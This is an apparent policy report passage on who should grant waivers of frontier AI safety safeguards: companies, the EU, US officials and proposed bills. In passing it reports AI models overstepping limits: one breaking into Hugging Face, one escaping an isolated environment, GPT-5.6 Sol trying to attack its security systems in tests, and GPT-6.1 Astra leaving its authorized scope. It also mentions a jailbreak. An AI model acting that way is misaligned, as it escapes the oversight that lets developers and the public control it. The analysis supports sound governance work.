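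In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten version by mid-November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new practices, including safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and from there to outside customers. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. The 2025 framework made the group's review a standard part of every covered release. The new wording may just be loose, but if OpenAI keeps it in the rewritten framework, the advisory group will be weaker.

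The group also needs staff to prepare its evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Outsiders have little way of knowing how much analysis the group now receives before it makes a recommendation.

OpenAI publishes a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under Californian and European law, and Anthropic also handles its legal duties separately. A company can therefore depart from its best-known safety policy without necessarily breaking a legal commitment.

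### Other developers

Other large developers also keep the decision inside the company. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework left approval of its response plans to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision to release a model. Meta's 2025 framework left that decision to a leadership team, which could approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. A committee is harder to rush than a single executive, but its members still work for the company that wants to release the model.

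Most of these documents leave plenty of room for judgment. METR compared twelve company policies in August 2025 and found that all of them included safeguards for deployment and eleven covered the security of model weights. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the quality of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found in any of the twelve would have scored only 52%.

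They found that companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. If a company has no stated stopping point, its executives can continue without waiving anything. The scores measure written policies rather than conduct, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. Still, a vague policy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is careful.

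METR notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most developers, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. A benchmark may be a poor measure of danger, but when an executive releases a model that failed one, there is a clear record of the failure, whereas whether an executive accepted a weak safety case is a matter of opinion.

### Looser filters for trusted users

A vaccine researcher may need answers that a filter against weapons-related requests would block, and a security team may need a model to attack the team's own network. Companies handle such cases by defining a class of trusted users in advance and giving them looser filters. In this report, that counts as an exemption rather than a waiver because it is part of the rule and has no end date.

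Besides exempting such users from its filters, Anthropic loosened its testing requirements in October 2024. Systems for trusted users, internal use and safety testing no longer had to pass the intensive adversarial testing that general products must pass, but they needed a combination of access controls and monitoring instead. OpenAI treats trust as one of three ways to argue that a model is safe from malicious users. It can show that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitors will catch misuse in time, or that the people with access will not misuse it. Evidence for the last includes identity checks and trusted customer relationships.

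These exemptions can do a lot of good. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model rated Critical for cybersecurity, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Defenders who find such flaws first can repair them, though an attacker with the same access could exploit them.

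The risk of an exemption grows with the number of people it covers. Suppose each customer has an independent 0.1% chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of its account. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 5% with 50 customers and 63% with 1,000. OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber within weeks to all approved customers of its access tier for advanced security work. Expanding a trusted class can change the risk more than a two-week waiver would, but neither company's policy includes a special approval procedure for such an expansion.

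An exemption is hard to tell from a waiver when a company makes exceptions to its entry criteria. A hospital that meets the published conditions and gets looser filters has received an exemption. If the company gives a large customer the same filters for a month despite a failed identity check, it has granted a waiver, even if it calls it something else.

### The Astra decisions

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in the second half of 2026 is the best-documented case of a company deciding how to apply its own strictest rule. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

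| Date in 2026 | Decision | OpenAI's stated reason | What it does not appear to have published |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Pause work on Astra that missed the new security requirements | Astra might be Critical | Who sorted the workloads |
| 28 August | Resume the largest reinforcement learning run | The new safety and security requirements were in place | Who judged that the run met them |
| 1 September | Rate Astra Critical and find its safeguards sufficient for release | Tests of its cyber abilities, safeguards and behaviour | The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |
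| 3 September | Begin the release, with advanced cyber functions for selected testers | Benefits to users and defenders, with strong safeguards | Who gave final approval |
| September | Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | It needed more time to meet safety standards | Who decided, and what would change the decision |

OpenAI's 1 September announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), uses "we" throughout and does not identify any executive, advisory group or board committee as having made the decision. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designate made the final decision, so one of them probably made this one. OpenAI may well have followed its procedure, but outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether it did, or whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group objected.

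It is also unclear which rule applied. The 2025 framework required a halt on Critical models until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that safeguards for a Critical model must cover malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. If this and the internal security requirements count as the missing Critical standard, OpenAI complied with the rule once they were in place. If the standard had to be in the framework, OpenAI waived the halt without saying so. It is most natural to say that OpenAI reinterpreted the rule. It decided that it could specify the standard outside the framework, and no outside body had to agree.

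The decision may still have been right. In one set of tests, users tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber requests. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In other tests, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests when run without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But whether an 8.5% failure rate is acceptable depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and how well the remaining filters work. OpenAI's framework calls for an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, and the announcement did not include one.

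In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. For advanced security work, however, it planned to start with a small group of testers and then expand access for defenders. It also treated accounts it considered high-risk more strictly than ordinary ones. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A company that only wanted to sell the model quickly would probably have tolerated fewer such mistakes.

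Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back. This is good evidence that insiders sometimes refuse themselves permission to release a model, even when they have a lot to lose.

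### The case for inside authority

The main reasons for companies to keep these decisions to themselves are that they know their models best, can act fast, and can protect secrets. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports each reason up to a point, but it supports letting companies stop work much more strongly than letting them waive a rule.

Insiders have better information than anyone else. They can test versions of a model that no outsider has seen, and they know which safeguards work. But they can be badly wrong. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. An outside reviewer might have made the same mistake, but someone who had not built the model might have asked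 for monitoring as a matter of routine.

Speed is a stronger argument for letting the company decide. In September 2026 another OpenAI model reached the live internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that monitoring systems flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. No government or international board could have responded as quickly. But a company rarely needs a waiver within 18 minutes. If an outside body takes a week to consider a request, the product is usually delayed by a week.

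Some evidence is dangerous to publish. While OpenAI was testing Astra, the model found and used two previously unknown software flaws, which the company then had to disclose privately so that others could repair them. Protecting such details limits who may see the evidence, but the company need not decide alone. Anthropic already plans to show outside reviewers its Risk Reports with almost nothing removed, and to bind those reviewers to confidentiality.

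### When the decider profits

The main objection to inside authority is that a company gains from a release but would bear only part of the harm. The break-even rule for precaution, p > C/(C + H), makes this exact. If the company would bear only a share s of the expected harm H, through lawsuits, lost customers and so on, then safeguards costing C are worthwhile for the company when

p > C/(C + sH)

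In the earlier invented example, with C at $1 billion and H at $10 billion, society should want safeguards when the chance of danger exceeds 9%. A company that would bear a tenth of the harm would want them only when it exceeds 50%. Between those figures, an executive who honestly calculated the company's interests could waive the safeguards and make the wrong decision for everyone else.

An outside authority can err in the other direction, toward too much caution. If it would take the full blame for a disaster but bear only a tenth of the harm from delay, it would require safeguards whenever the chance of danger was above about 1%. Some models that ought to be available would then be withheld. Moving the decision outside therefore doesn't make it neutral, but it does make the likely errors easier to reverse, since an authority can approve a withheld model a month later, while a company often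 cannot undo a release.

Small savings create the same pressure to waive safeguards as large launches. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed, and that the company requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On a run with a $100 million computing bill, that would add about $20 million. An executive who switched off the monitoring for one run would save that money at once, and usually nothing would visibly go wrong.

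The people who profit can often change the rule as well. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, points out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been able to revise it. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. A voluntary policy probably has to be revisable, because nobody can foresee which safeguards next year's models will need. But if a company can amend a rule whenever it becomes expensive to follow, the rule is more a forecast of the company's behaviour than a commitment.

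OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence against a purely cynical view. The company gave up weeks of training and at least one planned release, and no law seems to have forced it to. But it did so after an embarrassing public breach. It is much harder to say whether executives would be as careful without such a breach and with a competitor about to launch.

### Separating the power to stop from the power to waive

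A company could keep the advantages of inside authority by letting any one of several people stop a run but requiring all of them to approve a waiver. Suppose that three people each recognize a real danger 70% of the time, independently of one another. They will stop a dangerous run 97% of the time if any one of them can do so alone, but only 34% of the time if all three must agree. If each would wrongly approve a dangerous waiver request 10% of the time, again independently, 27% of such requests go through when any one of them can grant it, but only 0.1% when all three must agree. People who read the same report will not judge independently, so the real differences would be smaller. Letting one person stop a run would also cause more false alarms.

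Staff close to the work should therefore be able to halt it at once, while a waiver should require the consent of someone outside management. Anthropic's approval rule for marginal-risk arguments comes closest to this among the policies described here. The company could extend that rule to any temporary departure that weakens a safeguard, and have the trustees decide within a few days.

Outside assessors would help if the people with a vote saw their findings in time. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for matters such as conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Evaluating a safeguard is different from approving its absence, but an assessor who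 knows that a filter is missing can tell the board committee before the launch, while the directors can still reverse the decision.

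## Waivers decided by governments

A government has advantages over a company in deciding waivers because it earns no revenue from a launch and can bind every developer in its territory. But by December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States appears to have published a procedure for waiving the safeguards on a frontier model. European law lets a developer dispute whether the strictest rules cover its model. American officials had no binding federal rule to waive, yet in June 2026 they shut off one company's two best models and then allowed them back in stages, on terms they did not publish.

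### Disputing a classification in Europe

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, these are models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission then decides, and if it finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands.

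Article 52 allows a rebuttal rather than a waiver, because the developer has to show that the rule's purpose does not extend to its model. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a training run that goes wrong, and the resulting model is weaker than many below the threshold. The company can fairly argue that the compute figure is misleading in its case. If the Commission agrees, the decision needs no end date, because it rests on a fact about the model. A company that has a model as capable as its rivals' and needs two more weeks to finish a filter cannot make this argument. Its model poses the risk that the rule addresses, and Article 52 gives the Commission no power to excuse it for those two weeks.

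Article 52 also rightly assigns the burden of proof. The developer must demonstrate the absence of risk, so it cannot get a waiver just by pointing out that nobody has proved any danger.

The Commission can also classify a model below the compute figure if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The provider may ask for a reassessment only after six months and only with new reasons. It can also challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

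Article 46 of the same Act contains a true waiver, but for a different class of products: "high-risk" systems, which are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, policing or dispatching ambulances. Their providers must normally complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, before selling them. For exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health, a national market surveillance authority can allow a specific system onto the market for a limited period while the assessment continues. The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. In an emergency, police and civil protection services may start using a system before requesting permission, but they must stop at once and discard the results if the authority refuses.

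These terms meet most of the conditions for a sound waiver. The waiver requires a stated ground, covers a single system, and has a time limit. An authority outside the company decides whether to grant it, and other governments can object. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the waiver mostly postpones the formal proof of safety and leaves the safeguards in place.

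Article 46 does not apply to frontier models themselves because it suspends a procedure that general-purpose models never go through. Article 55 requires their developers to test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. An ambulance service might get early permission to use a dispatch system built on a frontier model, but the model's developer would still have to meet every duty in Article 55. A frontier developer that is two weeks late in Europe can therefore write a new justification for a shorter margin under the Code of Practice, or hope that the AI Office will not act.

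### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order directs officials to develop classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

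The developer of a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose those partners, who are supposed to use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order does not limit the time between the partners' access and a public release.

A developer that disagrees with a designation cannot appeal under the order, whose final section rules out any new right enforceable in court against the government. On paper, a developer hardly needs an appeal, because the scheme is voluntary and the order expressly authorizes no mandatory licensing or "preclearance". A company could decline to take part and release its model the same day without a waiver. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warned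 that the voluntary scheme leaves gaps in coverage if major developers decline, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department made the scheme look a good deal less voluntary.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards, after giving the government a preview. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June that required it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a legal analysis carried by Mondaq. Because it could not tell which users were American, it switched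 both models off for everyone.

American officials have long used export controls on chips and other hardware, but according to Mondaq's analysis they had never before used them to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the department relied on its national security powers. The Mondaq analysis links the episode to the department's growing use of "is informed" letters, which notify one exporter that a particular product now needs a licence. Such a letter creates a rule for a single company without public rulemaking.

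Accounts of the reason differ. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, wrote that Amazon had reportedly given the administration a report on a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak was said to threaten national security by opening up Mythos 5, and the White House was worried about access from China. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details. It understood from officials' verbal account that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It said it had reviewed a demonstration, which found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

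Anthropic argued that Fable added little marginal risk. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any jailbreak, and that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. It also warned that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer could make a model perfectly resistant.

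The second point is strong, because Anthropic had said at the launch that someone would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually, so the discovery of a narrow one was hardly surprising. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it concerns only the flaws exposed in one demonstration, and more skilled users might expose worse flaws with the same jailbreak. But officials could have checked the comparison quickly by running the same codebase through both companies' models. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed earlier to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major new models before and after release.

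On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users. This was a waiver, since the order itself remained in force. Mythos 5 was the less restricted model and came back first, but the waiver was sensibly narrow because it covered only those users. Neither the grounds nor the conditions seem to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had to add a safeguard in return.

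The department lifted the controls four days later. In a 30 June notice quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. The order therefore lasted 18 days, and the shutdown lasted 19.

### What discretion without criteria costs

Defenders of the order can argue that an official who learns of a serious jailbreak on a Friday afternoon has little time for procedure. Some of the evidence may have been secret, and Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own model. If the jailbreak had been as bad as officials feared, a shutdown within hours would have been the right response, and 19 days of lost service would have been a minor harm by comparison.

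But the reasons remain secret even though the emergency is over. Officials might have discovered a real danger that Anthropic then repaired, or they might have misread a harmless demonstration, and the public record is consistent with both. Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and that officials order shutdowns of 80% of the dangerous models and, through error or pressure, 10% of the harmless ones. Of every 100 models, they would shut down eight dangerous ones and nine harmless ones, so fewer than half of the orders would be justified. Without published reasons, other developers cannot tell which orders to learn from.

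The government had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wanted limits on military use of its models, and the two sides were still in court when the June order was issued. There is no public evidence that the dispute influenced the order, but the order would have been much easier to defend against that suspicion if the government had stated its criteria.

According to the analysis on Mondaq, Anthropic chose to cooperate instead of challenging the government's legal authority in court. That is understandable, because every day offline costs money and the agency it would be suing can end the shutdown. A customer, a legal technology company called Legion with staff in Canada, brought a challenge instead. A right of appeal gives the developer little protection if only a customer has an incentive to use it.

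Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. It objected to how officials had used the power.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a milder experience the same summer. According to press reports cited by Mondaq, the administration asked the company to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a smaller group of approved organizations while officials looked into security concerns. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, puts the restricted period at two weeks. She counted roughly 100 organizations on the government's approved list by August and found no published criteria for joining it.

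If OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 by agreeing to a request, then strictly speaking there was no rule to waive. But OpenAI had presumably noticed what happened to Anthropic. An official who can impose export controls within 90 minutes can usually get a delay by asking for one, and so does not need a licensing law. Whoever could tell OpenAI that two weeks were enough had much the same power as a waiver authority, but did not have to sign a waiver.

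De Mooy points out that the order's 30-day limit settled little in practice, because nobody had defined when the period began, what would justify extending it, or what happened when it ended. She would make release the default after a fixed period. To keep a model off the market longer, the government would have to name its legal authority and explain its reasons.

### Publishing the trigger

The White House finalized its review framework by early August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the administration nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

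The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy. The column argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that most knowledge of AI safety is in private companies. It says the review's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which the government would want to keep private anyway. That is a good reason to hide test results, but a poor one to hide the rules about who must submit a model and how long officials may take.

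De Mooy illustrates this distinction with older export rules. For decades the government published the encryption key length at which controls began but kept its assessment methods classified, so companies could tell whether the controls applied to them. She would do the same for AI, with a public list of the capabilities that trigger a review and classified tests for them. A review could end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length pending more evidence, or restriction under a named law. Officials would give written reasons each time, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. The public would get yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews.

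Publishing the trigger lets developers build models that stop just short of it. The problem is worse if the trigger is secret and officials tell only some companies where it lies. The note accompanying the Semafor column mentions a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier American products and exempt cheaper AI software. Outsiders could not contest this standing exemption because the rule containing it would be secret.

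### No waiver power in California

California's SB 53 does not seem to let any official waive its requirements. Large frontier developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish and report critical safety incidents to the state. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers the law covers, but only the legislature can change them.

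SB 53 has one provision that resembles a waiver. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to or stricter than the state's, and developers can then satisfy the state rule by following the federal one. The public gets at least the same protection, so this is an alternative way to comply rather than an exemption.

A government power to waive safeguards would have little use under a law like SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that under SB 53 the state trusts companies to design their own risk management but checks what they claim about it. The safeguards are mostly the company's own promises, so a developer that wants a weaker one can usually waive it without the state's permission, by amending its framework and publishing the reason.

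In November 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom released a plan that would extend disclosure to cases in which developers lose control of a model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The plan also discusses whether a "kill switch" for rogue models is feasible. If California adopts one, it will have to decide who may switch a model back on, and that person will hold something close to a waiver power.

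### Two written waiver rules

American officials have written explicit waiver rules for AI, though neither of the two main examples is about frontier safety.

The first governs the federal government's own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, requires agencies to take minimum precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output largely determines decisions that affect people's rights or safety. The precautions include testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of them for a specific use. The officer must first assess the system's risks in its setting and determine in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also track waivers and report them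 to OMB, and may revoke them.

The increased-risk ground is a good one that AI developers' policies could copy. For example, a security team may need a new tool to repair a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, and a month of testing would leave the flaw open. "Unacceptable impediment" is much looser, since almost any agency can describe a delay that way. The person who decides also works for the agency that wants to use the system, so the rule shares the main weakness of company waivers. Its advantage is that waivers are recorded, and De Mooy cites this OMB practice as a precedent for her proposed public log of waivers and extensions in the review of frontier models.

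The second rule is only a proposal, the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025. A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products under relaxed rules while officials watch. Under the bill, a company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have federal regulations waived or modified for an AI product. The agency responsible for each regulation would review the request, but the office's director could overrule a refusal. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed, up to a total of ten years. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

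The bill fails the test of a limited duration. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, the best models at the end of a two-year waiver would have 81 times as much as those at the start. A company that applied with a modest product could by then be running a very different one under the same waiver. The science office's power to overrule regulators is at least as troubling. An aviation or drug regulator knows why its rule exists, whereas the science office's job includes promoting AI. The Columbia investigators recommended the opposite arrangement for NASA, in which the body that owned the technical requirements would also decide on waivers.

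### Proposals before Congress

The events of 2026 led to several plans for a federal process with firmer rules. The plans differ most on who could keep a model off the market and what happens if the government is slow to act.

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which two House members, one from each party, introduced on 10 November. The bill would make NSA reviews compulsory. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes a private draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* discusses OpenAI's blueprint, which relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian AI testing body. *The Frontier Scenario*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, illustrates the group's own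 blueprint with a story about an invented company.

| Proposal | Who could keep a model off the market | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, because a developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations first | The developer may release after 30 days, or 60 if the government extends the review |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, at the request of the Commerce Department alone | The model stays available |
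| OpenAI's blueprint | No agency; CAISI would test models and recommend safeguards | The developer decides |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | A regulator that holds developers to their own published thresholds, with emergency orders for imminent and severe harm | The developer may proceed after 30 days, unless evaluators have asked in writing for more time |

Allowing a model's release by default when its government review runs late protects developers from an endless review, but it makes the safety rule depend on government staffing. Suppose 12 developers each submit four models a year, and a team of testers needs 30 days for each model. One team can finish about 12 reviews a year, so the 48 models require four teams. If a budget cut left only three, about 12 models a year would reach the market without review, in effect receiving a waiver. A better default would let a late review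 expire only for models below the developer's own capability thresholds, and require a signed extension or release for the others.

Anthropic's draft would limit the government's discretion the most. A judge could halt a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, the June order would almost certainly have failed this test. Nearly any attempt to enforce a buffer would fail it too, because buffers are designed to apply before a model becomes an imminent danger. The draft also imposes duties that apply earlier, including tests, published safety plans and outside reviews. But if a developer waived its own buffer, the government probably couldn't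 halt the model until the danger was close.

OpenAI's blueprint leaves the final decision with the developer. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by thezvi, welcomed the choice of a civilian body that tests mostly in the open, and warned that classified testing could in practice become a licensing system. He gave that warning before the June shutdown, and later events have supported it.

In the scenario from Americans for Responsible Innovation, government evaluators find that a model has crossed a cyber threshold, though the company's own tests had placed it just below. The company's published framework requires it to halt internal use of the model. It has seven days to propose fixes, and the dispute ends within weeks. Nobody grants the company a waiver, and it cannot quietly rewrite the framework. This is an attractive way to stop companies from amending rules that become burdensome. But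 the whole exchange stays confidential, so other developers would not learn that their own tests might have the same fault until the regulator updated its standards months later.

### Resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would have government scientists and security agencies define a common scale of AI hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The scale is modeled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and on laboratory biosafety levels. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would publish it within six months. A shared scale would give "Critical" the same meaning at Microsoft and OpenAI, which now define it differently.

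Federal examiners would also work permanently inside the companies that build the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during a model's development. Precedents include bank supervision and the Pentagon staff stationed in weapons factories. Companies that supplied AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could be liable if they knowingly concealed serious risks.

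The proposal doesn't say who could stop a model or excuse a missing safeguard. Examiners are an obvious but risky choice. They would know better than any other official whether a filter was late because of bad luck or neglect, but they would also share an office, month after month, with people who badly wanted to launch. In the scenario from Americans for Responsible Innovation, each company has a resident team of 10 to 12 people, and separate specialists from a national laboratory test the models. Nuclear regulation has a similar division. The senior staff who grant enforcement discretion work in a regional office or at headquarters rather than at the plant. An AI examiner could report the facts on a request within a day and leave the decision to someone who had never met the product team.

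Covering twelve companies with teams of that size would require 120 to 144 examiners, not counting testers. The examiners would have to understand frontier models well enough to notice when a six-week evaluation had been shortened to two weeks, and AI companies would be trying to hire them.

### Whether governments should hold the power

The best argument for letting governments grant waivers is that the people who bear the risk get some say over who grants them. An elected government can also be sued, investigated by its legislature and voted out, whereas the public cannot vote out a chief executive who has accepted too much risk. In November 2026 American voters gave the Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll which found that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on the choices of more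 than half of those voters.

A government can also see the whole industry, while each company can only guess at its competitors' unreleased models. An agency that tests every developer's models can check a marginal-risk argument directly and notice if five companies each ask for a small waiver in the same month. This industry-wide view may be the most useful thing a public authority can add, and it doesn't require officials to have more expertise than the company's engineers.

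Governments will often lack the expertise and resources to judge waivers. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the US government must start rebuilding its expertise now. The Congressional Research Service found that Executive Order 14409 left resources and technical roles unclear. Money could fix some of this, but private testers cannot fully replace the government. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

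Political pressure is harder to fix, and the Commerce Department's record on chips is a worrying precedent. An export licence works like a waiver because it lets a named buyer receive goods that the rules otherwise forbid. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese buyers, including firms that the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies, though none had shipped by then. House Democrats are investigating whether financial interests influenced the department's decisions. A department spokesman said that it had followed proper procedure in one disputed case. Whatever the inquiry finds, an AI developer whose filter is late could also lobby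 the government for a waiver.

The government is also a customer. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, so the NSA judges the cyber abilities of models that it may want for its own operations. It might hold a model back from the public to keep an advantage, or press for the release of a model it needs. Both motives are unrelated to whether the safeguards are ready, so the official who decides on a waiver should not come from an agency that plans to use the model.

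A government's power to grant waivers is safer when several institutions share it. A civilian testing body could establish the facts, an official who has no use for the model could decide within a fixed time, and a court could review the decision. Publishing the grounds, conditions and end date of each waiver would reveal few secrets. The Commerce Department could have published these details on 26 June without describing the jailbreak.

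## Waivers where several companies share the frontier

When companies decide for themselves whether to waive a safety buffer, the most permissive company determines how much protection the public gets. A government, by contrast, can refuse a waiver to every developer in its territory.

Suppose five developers can each release a model without a weapons filter, and each would do so 10% of the time. If they decide independently, at least one goes ahead in 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of cases. If all five had to consent, a release would go ahead in 0.1⁵ of cases, or one in 100,000. To reduce the 41% to 10% without changing who decides, every developer would have to cut its own rate to about 2%.

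Real developers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. If all five always reacted to events the same way, at least one would waive the filter in only 10% of cases, but in those cases all five would.

### Three meanings of plural commercial governance

The phrase "plural commercial governance" has no settled meaning. It could describe rival developers, rival private regulators, or a single developer with many shareholders around the world. Different people would decide on a waiver in each case.

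Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a system in which private companies develop AGI, investors from many countries own shares in them, and governments set the rules. He considers versions with one leading company and with several, and takes no position on which is better.

In the single-company version, governments could help the leader stay ahead with subsidies, tax breaks and "regulatory waivers". They could also restrict its competitors' access to chips, and the US government could agree not to enforce antitrust law when the leader buys its rivals. None of this applies in the version with several companies. Bostrom does not specify which regulations would be waived. Waiving planning rules for a data center might extend the company's lead and give it more time for safety work, whereas waiving a safeguard would remove some of the safety that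 the lead was meant to provide.

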